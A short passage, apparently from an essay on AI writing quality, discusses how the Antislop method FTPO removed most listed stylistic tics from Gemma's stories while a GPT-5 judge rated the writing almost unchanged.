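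Lambert could reasonably reply that he means good writing, which takes more than avoiding tics. *Antislop*'s own scores support him. After FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns from Gemma's stories, GPT-5 rated the writing almost the same as before. Either the stories were no better without their tics, or GPT-5 failed to detect the improvement, and a company that relies on such a judge would see little reason to remove the tics.
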